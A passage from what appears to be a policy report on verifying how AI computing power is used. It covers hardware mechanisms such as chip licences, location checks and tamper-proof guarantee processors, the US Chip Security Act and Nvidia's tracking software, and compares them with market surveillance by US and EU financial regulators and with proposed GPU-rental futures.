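A chip that tracks an allowance can also enforce it. In Petrie's scheme, the chip generates a random number and a licensing authority signs it. The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and then renews the allowance. If the allowance reaches zero before it is renewed, the security blocks interrupt essential parts of the chip, so it stops working properly.

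A less severe version would slow the chip down. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance, and compares it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. At 1% speed, a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s would take almost eight years instead of 29 days. An authority could also tie the licence to a location check, so that a chip stops working if the check can't confirm that it is in a permitted region.

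Remote shut-off gives great power to whoever signs the licences. A government that controlled the key could disable another country's data centres during a trade dispute, so Ansari expects many states to reject the idea. The usual reply is to require signatures from several governments, but whether this prevents one government from acting alone depends on the approval rule. If every signatory must approve a renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. A majority rule would avoid this, but a large enough bloc could still shut out a rival. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, including what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer.

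### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most complete design combines all four functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside, and can read the instructions and data that go in and out, as well as part of the chip's internal state.

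The guarantee processor uses this access to issue signed claims, which work like receipts. During a large training run, the guarantee processors on thousands of chips would exchange encrypted records and combine them. The verifier might then learn only that a certain model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, and not the exact number, the model's design or the training data. Ansari adds that such a system could use compute accounting to support negative claims, for example that a set of chips never trained a model above a limit.

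The enclosure has to protect the processor from the chip's owner. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims. Designers could also have it blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor can be limited to reporting, or it can enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a large training run without a safety test. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. They also suggest that the device block the chip unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep security and rules up to date, but it would bring back much of the shut-off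 problem, because whoever approves the updates could stop the chips within that interval by withholding one.

Rival states would have to trust the design, so it would be open source, and all sides would have to be satisfied with the security of the factories and suppliers. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari adds that passing all of the chip's traffic through the guarantee processor would slow the chip down, and nobody has published by how much.

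### Why the strongest mechanisms are the least mature

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It grades each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, while "near-term" ones don't need fundamental research before engineers could build them. "Requires R&D" applies to plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" applies to concepts with no clear way of building them.

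| Mechanism | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|
| Billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by reply delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Licences that the chip checks | Near-term using existing commercial features; requires R&D to withstand states |
| Workload attestation, on-chip metering, guarantee processors, built-in off-switches | Requires R&D |
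| Built-in limits on links between chips, approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

None of the mechanisms in the top grade needs a new chip feature. Nvidia now offers location checks to customers, so they would probably get a higher grade today than the one Ansari published in April 2026.

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are in the lower rows, partly because a treaty has to work even when the owner is a state that has its own laboratories and unlimited time alone with the chips. Weak commercial demand is another reason. Chip companies built attestation and encryption because customers wanted to protect their models from cloud providers and thieves, but few customers would pay extra for a chip that reports on them. Petrie and colleagues hope that demand for secure models, together with export controls, will pay for most of the components anyway. That seems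 plausible for encryption between chips, but less so for an enclosure that can resist tampering by its owner.

Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering. The meters would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough for a regulator to rely on. If development started at the beginning of 2027, a regulator could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because the plan depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and their hold on the market may weaken by then.

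Older chips would remain outside the system, though new ones could outnumber them fairly quickly. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, chips made during the four years of deployment would supply about 94% of it. But the remaining 6% would equal all the capacity that existed when deployment began. If development had taken 18 months to 4 years before that, this older capacity would be about 3 to 16 times today's total, far more than a large training run needs. Petrie and colleagues accept that their design could govern only the most advanced AI. A regulator would still need registers and inspections for the older chips.

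### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have so far focused on where chips are, because they want to stop smuggling to China. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though Feldgoise told her that such figures are very uncertain. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also require chip companies to share credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

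The committee's text gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within other countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. That wording would probably exclude guarantee processors and other designs that still need research. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic on-site audits would also qualify, and that the text does not require them to be random or unannounced. An operator who knew the date of an audit could move diverted chips back before the inspectors arrived.

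In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements as "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own product has since made the objection largely moot.

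The bill's supporters are now trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Pressure for chip controls grew in November after a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the scandal as a cause of the late push in Congress.

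On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act to the final bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act had changed little in the negotiations and would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress still had to pass the final bill, a version of which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

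The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring may matter more than the vote. CSET found that inventory monitoring tools fell short on security, so a Commerce Department rule that accepted them could satisfy the act but still be easy for smugglers to evade.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia launched its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an option for customers. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's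 export-control agency.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as two and a half H100s, together they would provide less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalty for customers who ignore it. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

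Foreign buyers may distrust any chip that communicates with an American server. China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether the location feature could give the United States a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that it could. Nvidia says the agent can only read data, not change a machine's settings, and has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this. The published code should ease worries about the agent, but it doesn't let buyers inspect the chip itself.

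*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether mandatory controls of this kind would preserve global trust in American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that location checks would help exports, because without them the government must either restrict sales broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. This argument is reasonable for buyers in countries that Washington might otherwise cut off, but it offers little to buyers who already have access and now have to accept monitoring.

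Monitoring software can create its own risks. Lava found the B300s because their operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, where anyone could read the chips' models and serial identifiers without a password. Lava also found a flaw in the tool that would let an attacker crash the monitoring. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but a regulator who treats missing reports as suspicious would have to allow for such failures.

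### What would a regulator receive?

With current chips, a provider's records would also include evidence that a chip is genuine and an upper bound on its distance from a known location. The proposed chips would add much more.

| Question | Provider's records | Chips on sale now | Proposed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Yes, if the identity checks work | No | No |
| Is the chip genuine and in the declared region? | Only the provider's word | Yes, on recent chips | Yes |
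| How many operations did it perform? | A rough estimate from chip-hours | A count the owner might alter | A signed count |
| Did the operations go into one model? | Only indirect signs | No | A signed claim from all the chips involved |

The gain would be largest where a company owns its chips. The Chip Security Act applies only to chips abroad, so it would not help with American companies' data centres in the United States. It also would not give the Commerce Department data on how much computation the chips abroad had performed.

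Under Nvidia's current arrangement, the agent sends readings such as power, temperature and utilisation to the company's servers in near real time, while the export-control agency gets only evidence of identity and location, and only when it carries out an audit. This delay may be acceptable for finding smuggled chips, provided somebody acts on a missing chip before the next audit. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to report, and it called smuggling "a nonfactor" after Lava's discovery. A regulator that depended on Nvidia's alerts would therefore need a way to check that none were missing.

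Even a reliable location may not show who is using a chip or for what. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass its location check in both cases, so the regulator would have to look in the provider's customer files to tell them apart.

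## What must exchanges watch, and what do their regulators receive?

Financial law requires an exchange to watch trading as it happens and step in when something goes wrong. Its regulator mostly receives standardised records a day or more later, and can ask for more. Like a cloud provider, an exchange sees what its customers do before any official can, and earns its money from them.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and most swaps, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the options based on them. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. In a swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate.

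### Real-time monitoring is the exchange's job

A US futures exchange must follow a list of "core principles". The fourth makes the exchange responsible for preventing manipulation and price distortion, and requires it to monitor trading in real time and be able to reconstruct it accurately afterwards. The detailed rules, in sections 38.250 to 38.258 of the federal code on commodities (reproduced by CustomsMobile), require the exchange to collect data on individual traders, watch prices and volumes for anything abnormal, and put every electronic order through risk controls before the order can be executed. The exchange must also be able to pause or halt the market.

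Section 38.157 is broader. According to eCFR's *Real-time market monitoring*, the exchange must monitor all trading on its electronic platform in real time and have the authority to change prices or cancel trades after a malfunction or a mistaken order. Under the CFTC's guidance, also on CustomsMobile, monitoring during the day should be able to detect unusual volumes and traders who exceed their position limits, which cap how much of a contract one trader may hold.

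The CFTC becomes involved later. The exchange must "promptly" notify CFTC staff of significant disruptions, and must hand over its trading records in a form, manner and time that the CFTC finds acceptable. These sections don't require a live feed to the government, but because the CFTC decides what timing is acceptable, it could ask for the records much sooner if it had a use for them.

This arrangement makes sense because only the exchange can act within seconds. Even if the regulator saw a price collapse at the same moment as the exchange, it would have to call the exchange to stop it.

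### Large positions, reported the next morning

The CFTC routinely learns who holds large positions. Once a customer's position in a contract reaches a set reporting level, the broker must report on that account every business day. Under eCFR's *Reports by Reporting Markets, Futures Commission Merchants, Clearing Members, and Foreign Brokers*, the reports include the account's positions at the close of trading, contracts bought and sold that day, and deliveries.

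If a fund crosses the reporting level on a Monday, its broker must send the position report and the names of the account's owners and controllers by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the remaining identity details by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The CFTC can ask for more information about the fund's dealings through a "special call", which a trader must answer within one business day, according to CustomsMobile's *Information to be furnished by traders*. Under the know-your-customer scheme for cloud providers, a customer with 100,000 chips had about two weeks between the first warning and the threshold. That is plenty of time by the standards of futures brokers, though a broker has normally identified its customer before the first trade.

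The rules also deal with customers who split their activity across accounts. A broker must treat all accounts that one person owns or controls as a single account when it decides whether they are reportable. A trader who stays below the reporting level at each of several brokers could still escape these reports, because each broker combines only the accounts it holds. However, the exchange can see the trades, and the CFTC can ask exchanges for daily trade data that identify the traders.

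Another difficulty is the omnibus account, in which an intermediary pools its customers' trades. The broker sees the intermediary but not its customers. For the busiest of these accounts, the CFTC can demand that the intermediary identify the customer accounts it contains. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider and sublets them creates the same problem for the provider.

The daily report shows positions at the close, so a trader could exceed a limit at noon and be back under it by evening without the CFTC noticing. The law leaves detecting intraday violations to the exchange, which must be able to reconstruct the day's trading well enough to find them.

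### Instant access to yesterday's swaps

Many swaps are traded privately rather than on an exchange. US law therefore created swap data repositories, companies that store a record of each contract for regulators. If the parties used a trading platform, the platform reports the swap; otherwise, one of the parties does. The record identifies both parties and includes the type of contract, its size, its price terms and any later changes.

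Reports originally had to arrive "as soon as technologically practicable". In 2020 the CFTC extended the deadline for most of them to the end of the next business day, according to its rule on GovInfo. Some smaller parties to private swaps have one more day. The rule for trades on platforms still had the next-day deadline in the version FindLaw published in January 2025.

The CFTC has "direct electronic access" to the repositories, which LegalFix's *Section 49.17* defines as web access to "real-time swap transaction data" plus scheduled transfers to the CFTC's own systems. An official can therefore query a repository at any time, but the full record of a swap may not be there until the day after the deal. Separate rules require faster publication of each swap's price and size, without the parties' names and with delays for large trades.

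The difference between querying data quickly and having fresh data would matter just as much for computing power. If a provider updated its usage records once a month, a regulator with a permanent login to them would have little advantage over one that received monthly reports.

### Incidents within 24 hours

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI ("Systems Compliance and Integrity"), which deals with problems in the platforms themselves. It covers stock exchanges, clearing houses and large alternative trading platforms, and applies to system failures, break-ins and cases where a system doesn't work as the law or the platform's own rules require.

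When the responsible staff have reasonable grounds to conclude that such an event has occurred, the platform must notify the SEC immediately. It must send a written notice within 24 hours describing the event, the affected systems and, as far as the platform knows, the effect on the market and the steps it is taking. The platform then sends updates until it has solved the problem, and a final report once it has finished investigating. For disruptions and break-ins with little or no effect, a quarterly summary is enough.

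Of the US duties described here, this one comes closest to immediate reporting, and it covers rare events. The deadline is counted from when staff reach a conclusion, not from when the event happens, so a platform with poor monitoring can report long after the event and still meet the deadline.

### The flash crash and the search for its cause

Unlike these systems, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) follows a share order from one market to another. Its history shows what is required to combine the records of many competing platforms.

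On 6 May 2010, US shares lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes and then recovered most of it. Part of the fall took place in share-index futures on the Chicago exchange CME, where prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC published their explanation on 30 September, 147 days later. They identified an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as the trigger.

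All trading in that futures contract took place on one exchange. Share trading was much harder to track because it was spread over many exchanges and private platforms. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources that regulators had at the time. One audit trail covered shares and another covered options, and both had begun as conditions of settlements with the SEC, in 1996 and 2000. Regulators could also send brokers questionnaires called "blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades. Combining the sources was slow and prone to error because they used different formats and did not always share an identifier linking records of the same order.

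The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. Its proposal would have required exchanges and brokers to report most events in real time. After the industry objected to the cost, the SEC adopted a rule in July 2012 (Rule 613) that moved the deadline to 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

Even so, building the system took another twelve years. Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, to agree on a joint plan for its design, which the SEC approved in November 2016. The exchanges missed the first reporting date a year later and replaced their main contractor in 2019. Brokers started reporting in stages in 2020. In July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the system was complete, fourteen years after the crash that prompted it.

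### Following one order through several firms

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange and passes 4,000 to a second broker, which sends them to another exchange. Each firm reports when it receives the order, passes it on, changes or cancels it, or completes a trade. Each report includes an order identifier. The central system matches the identifiers at every handover and gives the whole chain one number, so an investigator can see that all four firms handled the same order.

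Both the sender and the receiver report a handover, which gives the system a way to spot missing or mistaken records. But a wrong identifier breaks the chain, so firms get time to correct their reports. This is what happens to trades made on a Monday:

| Step | Deadline (Eastern Time) |
|---|---|
| Exchanges and brokers report | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| The system tells them about errors | Tuesday, noon |
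| Regulators can see the raw data | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
| Firms send corrections | Thursday, 8 a.m. |
| Regulators can see corrected, linked data | The following Tuesday, 8 a.m. |

Staff at the SEC and the exchanges' own regulatory departments can query the data. Orders matter as well as trades because some forms of manipulation depend on orders that the trader never means to complete. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders to move the price and then cancels them. Blue sheets would not show this. The SEC has also cited the audit trail's data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. (Front-running means trading ahead of an order that one knows is coming.)

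The SEC can see some trading activity before the audit trail becomes available on Wednesday. It has a tool that collects public feeds, which carry prices and completed trades as they happen. These feeds don't show who placed an order or where it came from, so they are much more useful for seeing that something is wrong than for finding out who did it.

### Cost, personal data and control

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, about four and a half times that estimate. Much of the increase came from the amount of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many.

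The exchanges brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, mainly by storing and processing less. An amendment the SEC approved in March 2026 lets them delete all data older than three years. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) lists looser processing deadlines among the other savings. They can delete the quotes of options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, after six months. The median daily number of quotes in the options market had grown from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

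Personal data caused a separate dispute. The original plan called for customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, which would have put the details of millions of investors in one place. The SEC dropped that requirement in 2020, and in February 2025 it also stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to erase the personal data they had already collected.

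The audit trail now identifies customers by an anonymous number. The broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into a code, and a separate, isolated system converts that code again. The same person should get the same number at every broker, so an investigator can see that one customer traded through five firms without knowing who it is. To get a name, the investigator must ask the brokers, usually through the electronic version of the blue sheets. The method works less well for foreigners, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and so get several numbers.

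This seems a sensible compromise, because most searches for suspicious patterns don't require a name, and investigators make the extra request only when they have a reason to. But the request takes time, and brokers still have to maintain the older system that the audit trail was partly meant to replace.

The most persistent dispute was over who pays for the system and who controls it. The exchanges own it jointly, and each has one vote. Since several exchanges often belong to the same company, FINRA complained that four groups controlled 21 of 27 votes. Brokers had to help pay for the system but had no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The exchanges kept the system running on reserves.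 An interim arrangement now splits the cost equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, but brokers' fees under it end in March 2028. Opponents have challenged this arrangement in court too.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as before, directly to the SEC or a contractor, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC still considered the system necessary but found it hard to run with 29 owners. Some conservatives had wanted to abolish it. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that a takeover was unlikely before late 2027. The industry would probably still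 bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which tend to pass them on.

The CFTC has therefore moved away from immediate reporting for swaps, and the SEC did the same between its 2010 audit trail proposal and the final rule. In April 2026 the SEC also asked what would happen if the audit trail collected data less often than daily.

### The same division in European law

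The EU's Market Abuse Regulation makes the same split for shares, bonds and derivatives. Under Article 16, trading venue operators must have systems to prevent and detect insider dealing and market manipulation, and must report suspicious orders and trades to the national authority "without delay". The detailed standards require these systems to cover every order, including those that traders changed or cancelled, and to produce alerts. Staff then examine the alerts, and the operator reports only the cases that still look suspicious.

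A venue that set its alerts to trigger too rarely would send the authority very few reports, much as a cloud provider could miss training by choosing a convenient threshold for its classifier. The regulation reduces this risk by giving brokers and other firms that arrange trades a similar duty, so a second firm may report what the venue missed. The authority also gets data on trading that no one has flagged as suspicious. Under another law, investment firms must report their completed trades by the end of the next working day, and venues must keep data on all orders for at least five years in case the authority requests it.

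The European Market Infrastructure Regulation requires derivatives, including futures and swaps, to be reported to trade repositories similar to the American ones, again by the next working day. Since 2024 the standard report has had 203 fields. Unlike in the American system, both parties to a private contract normally have to report it, or arrange for someone to do so for them, and the repositories check whether the two reports agree. Double reporting costs more than the American method, but it gives the regulator a reason to investigate when the reports differ.

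The EU's crypto-asset law, MiCA, comes closer to giving regulators a live view of trading. Article 76 requires a crypto trading platform either to keep data on all orders available to the authority for at least five years or to give the authority access to its order book, the current list of offers to buy and sell, so that it can monitor trading. A platform that chooses the first option does not have to provide live access. MiCA also requires platforms to detect and report suspected abuse themselves, even if the authority is monitoring the order book.

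The main records in both jurisdictions compare as follows.

| Record | Who supplies it | Main contents | Deadline | Who can see it | How long it is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US futures exchange's audit trail | The exchange | Orders, changes, trades and accounts | Recorded as trading happens; handed over when the CFTC requires | The exchange and the CFTC | At least 5 years |
| US large-trader reports | Brokers and clearing members | Closing positions, owners and controllers | 9 a.m. next business day | CFTC | 5 years at the reporting firm |
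| US swap repositories | Trading platform or one party | Parties, contract, size, price and changes | Next business day for most | CFTC and other approved authorities | 5 years after the swap ends, then 10 in archive |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges and brokers | Every stage of an order, with an anonymous customer number | 8 a.m. next trading day | SEC and exchanges' regulatory staff | 3 years for most data |
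| Regulation SCI notices | Exchanges, clearing houses and large platforms | Systems affected, effect on the market, repairs | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours | SEC | 5 years |
| EU suspicious-trade reports | Trading venues and brokers | Suspicious orders and trades, with reasons | Without delay | National authority | 5 years |
| EU trade repositories | Normally both parties | 203 standard fields | Next working day | EU and national authorities, central banks | 10 years after the contract ends |
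| EU crypto order data | The trading platform | All orders and the trades that result | On request, or through access to the order book | National authority | At least 5 years |

### Where the comparison with computing power holds

Exchanges and cloud providers can both see more of their customers' activity than outsiders can, and both can cut off a customer immediately. This supports making the provider primarily responsible for monitoring, requiring it to report serious events quickly, and giving the regulator routine data later.

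In both finance and cloud computing, activity is also spread over several platforms, and no single platform has data on all of it. One remedy from finance that might transfer well is the anonymous customer number, which would let a regulator add up a company's chip-hours across providers without storing its name in the central file.

Another is the SEC's large-trader number. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC and give the number it issues to every broker they use. Brokers must also keep track of customers who appear to be large traders but have not registered. A similar rule for computing power would put the first duty on the customer, the only party that knows about all of its accounts. The rule would do little to stop a customer determined to hide, but it would make hiding itself a clear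 offence.

The data are also confidential in both cases, since orders can reveal a fund's strategy and chip rentals can reveal an AI company's plans. In 2016 the SEC required details in the audit trail that it later spent six years removing. The dispute over the audit trail suggests that a regulator should decide at the start which personal or commercial details it needs.

Data volume should be much less of a problem for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of about 16 million H100s. One record per chip per hour would come to about 140 billion records a year. The audit trail received more than four times that many on an average trading day in 2024. A regulator would also deal with far fewer firms than the SEC does.

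### Where it fails

A stock order has the same few fields on every exchange: the security, the price, the quantity, the time and whether the customer is buying or selling. The exchange already has this information because its system needs it to carry out the trade. A cloud provider can record the customer, the type and number of chips, and the start and end times in a standard format, but it doesn't need to know what a job is for to run it. To find out, it would have to ask the customer or use a classifier, and the classifiers tested so far cannot distinguish a short fine-tuning job from part of a huge training run.

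A chip-hour is also less definite than a share, since it can represent very different numbers of operations. Linking records is even harder. The audit trail can follow an order because every firm that handles it passes on an identifier, but no comparable identifier follows a model from one cloud to another. A regulator could try to create one from hashes. If a developer stopped training at one provider and continued at a second, the hash of the last version saved at the first should match the hash of the starting version at the second. But a dishonest developer could prevent the match by slightly changing a single parameter, which would produce a completely different hash.

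Trades also have a settled legal meaning. A completed trade is a contract that obliges one party to deliver and the other to pay, and a large body of law defines which kinds of trading are abusive. The law has no comparable categories for workloads. Whether a job counts towards a threshold may depend on what the developer later does with the result, such as training a model on synthetic data the job generated, so a provider could not always classify the job correctly while it was running.

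This difference is easy to exaggerate, because some financial offences also depend on purpose. An order placed to spoof the market can look exactly like an honest one that the trader later cancels. Exchanges look for patterns, have staff review the alerts and refer suspicious cases to someone with the power to question the trader. Cloud providers could do the same. But an exchange knows for certain what the trader did and has to establish only the intention, while a cloud provider may not know what the customer did or why.

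Finally, even a trade that bypasses every exchange has a second party with its own record, and the law can require one or both parties to report it. A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no such counterparty. An exchange can also cancel a mistaken trade, but a cloud provider that stops a forbidden training run cannot recover copies of the model that the customer has already moved elsewhere.

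## Is the financial model being applied to computing power?

Parts of financial regulation came closer to being applied to AI chips in 2026. Exchanges prepared to offer futures on the price of renting chips, and several powerful backers called for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. Futures trading could give regulators better data on rental prices and capacity, and the FINRA-style body would send examiners to AI developers. So far, neither requires cloud providers to report what their customers' chips are computing.

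### How a GPU-rental future works

A company that plans to rent chips in six months risks a rise in rents before then. A compute future lets it fix the price now. In the simplest version, each contract covers one chip for one month and settles in cash against an index of rental prices, so no chips change hands.

Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s for a month of 730 hours, and the futures price for that month is $2.50 an hour (an invented figure). The company buys 1,000 contracts, which cover 730,000 chip-hours, and later rents the chips from its usual provider. If the index ends above $2.50, the seller of the futures pays the company the difference, and if it ends below, the company pays the seller.

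| Index price per hour | Rent for the chips | Gain or loss on the futures | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1,460,000 | –$365,000 | $1,825,000 |
| $2.50 | $1,825,000 | 0 | $1,825,000 |
| $3.00 | $2,190,000 | +$365,000 | $1,825,000 |

A cloud provider with chips to rent out could sell futures to protect itself against falling rents. Traders who neither own nor need chips can bet on the price in either direction.

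The net cost stays the same only if the company's own rent follows the index. If its provider charged $3.20 while the index was $3.00, the company would pay $146,000 more than planned. That could easily happen, because rents for the same chip vary widely between providers, regions and types of contract.

### Rival contracts and rival indexes

CME, the Chicago exchange group, was the first of the big exchanges to set a launch date. In May, CME Group (2026) announced a partnership with Silicon Data, which publishes daily benchmarks of on-demand rental rates for AI chips. In August, a second release from CME Group (2026) described two futures contracts, one on the H100 and one on the newer B200. Each represents a month's rent, and trading was to start on 5 October if regulators did not object.

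CME's competitor ICE plans contracts on an index from Ornn, a start-up. Architect, a derivatives exchange run by a former president of FTX US, is also preparing contracts. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, reports that the three are using different price benchmarks. Another start-up, Liquid Compute, has applied to open a US exchange for compute futures and options, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*

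The companies behind the indexes have interests of their own. Silicon Data draws on about 100 sources and doesn't broker rentals, but one of its backers is DRW, a trading firm. Ornn arranges rentals, so it earns money in the market whose price it measures. A regulator therefore has reason to ask how each company produces its figures, though these interests don't show that either index is wrong.

### What the US regulator asked

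The CFTC, the US futures regulator, published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) on 21 August 2026. Its chairman, Michael Selig, clearly wants a compute derivatives market. He says in Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) that America cannot win the AI race without a robust one. But the request notes that compute may not yet be standardised, interchangeable or widely traded enough to support futures. It proposes no rules, as Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*.

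The main difficulty is that buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private. The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that these two-party deals account for most of the market's economic value and that the parties seldom disclose them. An index based on these deals would represent the market better than one based on on-demand prices, but it would be harder to check because outsiders can't see the deals. The CFTC therefore asks whether a contract should be allowed to settle on data that it "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil", whether anyone has audited such data, and what any audit concluded.

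US law lets an exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Someone holding 100,000 of the monthly contracts described above would gain $730,000 for every cent the index rose. If the holder were a cloud provider whose advertised rates fed the index, raising those rates might cost it little, especially if few customers rented at them. The CFTC asks what would stop a provider from doing this, or from moving its chips onto or off a rental platform whose prices count towards the index. It also raises the possibility that futures would change how providers publish rates, structure private reservations and divide capacity among customers.

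An exchange must monitor its own market for manipulation, and the CFTC asks how it could do this when the prices originate elsewhere. One possibility it suggests is expecting or requiring the exchange to have an information-sharing arrangement with each rental platform and compute provider whose transactions or advertised rates enter the index. Silicon Data's index has about 100 sources, so this could mean many agreements. The CFTC also asks whether the necessary surveillance is technically, operationally and legally feasible.

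This question matters most for verifying how computing power is used, because such agreements would let a financial regulator obtain some providers' commercial records. But the CFTC has only asked whether the agreements should exist. It has not specified what records they would cover or how quickly providers would have to supply those records.

The request also asks whether compute markets raise greater money-laundering and know-your-customer concerns than older commodity markets, and what difficulties brokers might have in setting up the checks. These checks would mainly identify futures traders, unlike the proposed identity rules for cloud customers. They would not cover a company that rented chips through a front company but never traded futures.

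The CFTC mentions that a contract might be for a stated number of tokens produced by a language model, rather than for chip-hours. A price per token would be closer to what many AI customers buy, but further from the chip-hours a verifier needs to estimate training computation.

### The missed launch and the replies

The public had until 20 October to respond, 60 days in all and 15 days past CME's planned launch. The request did not itself postpone the contracts. Under US law, an exchange can certify that a new contract meets the rules or ask the CFTC to approve it, and must submit the terms either way. But in September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. At the start of November, Newcomer reported that neither CME nor ICE had received approval and that CME had postponed its launch.

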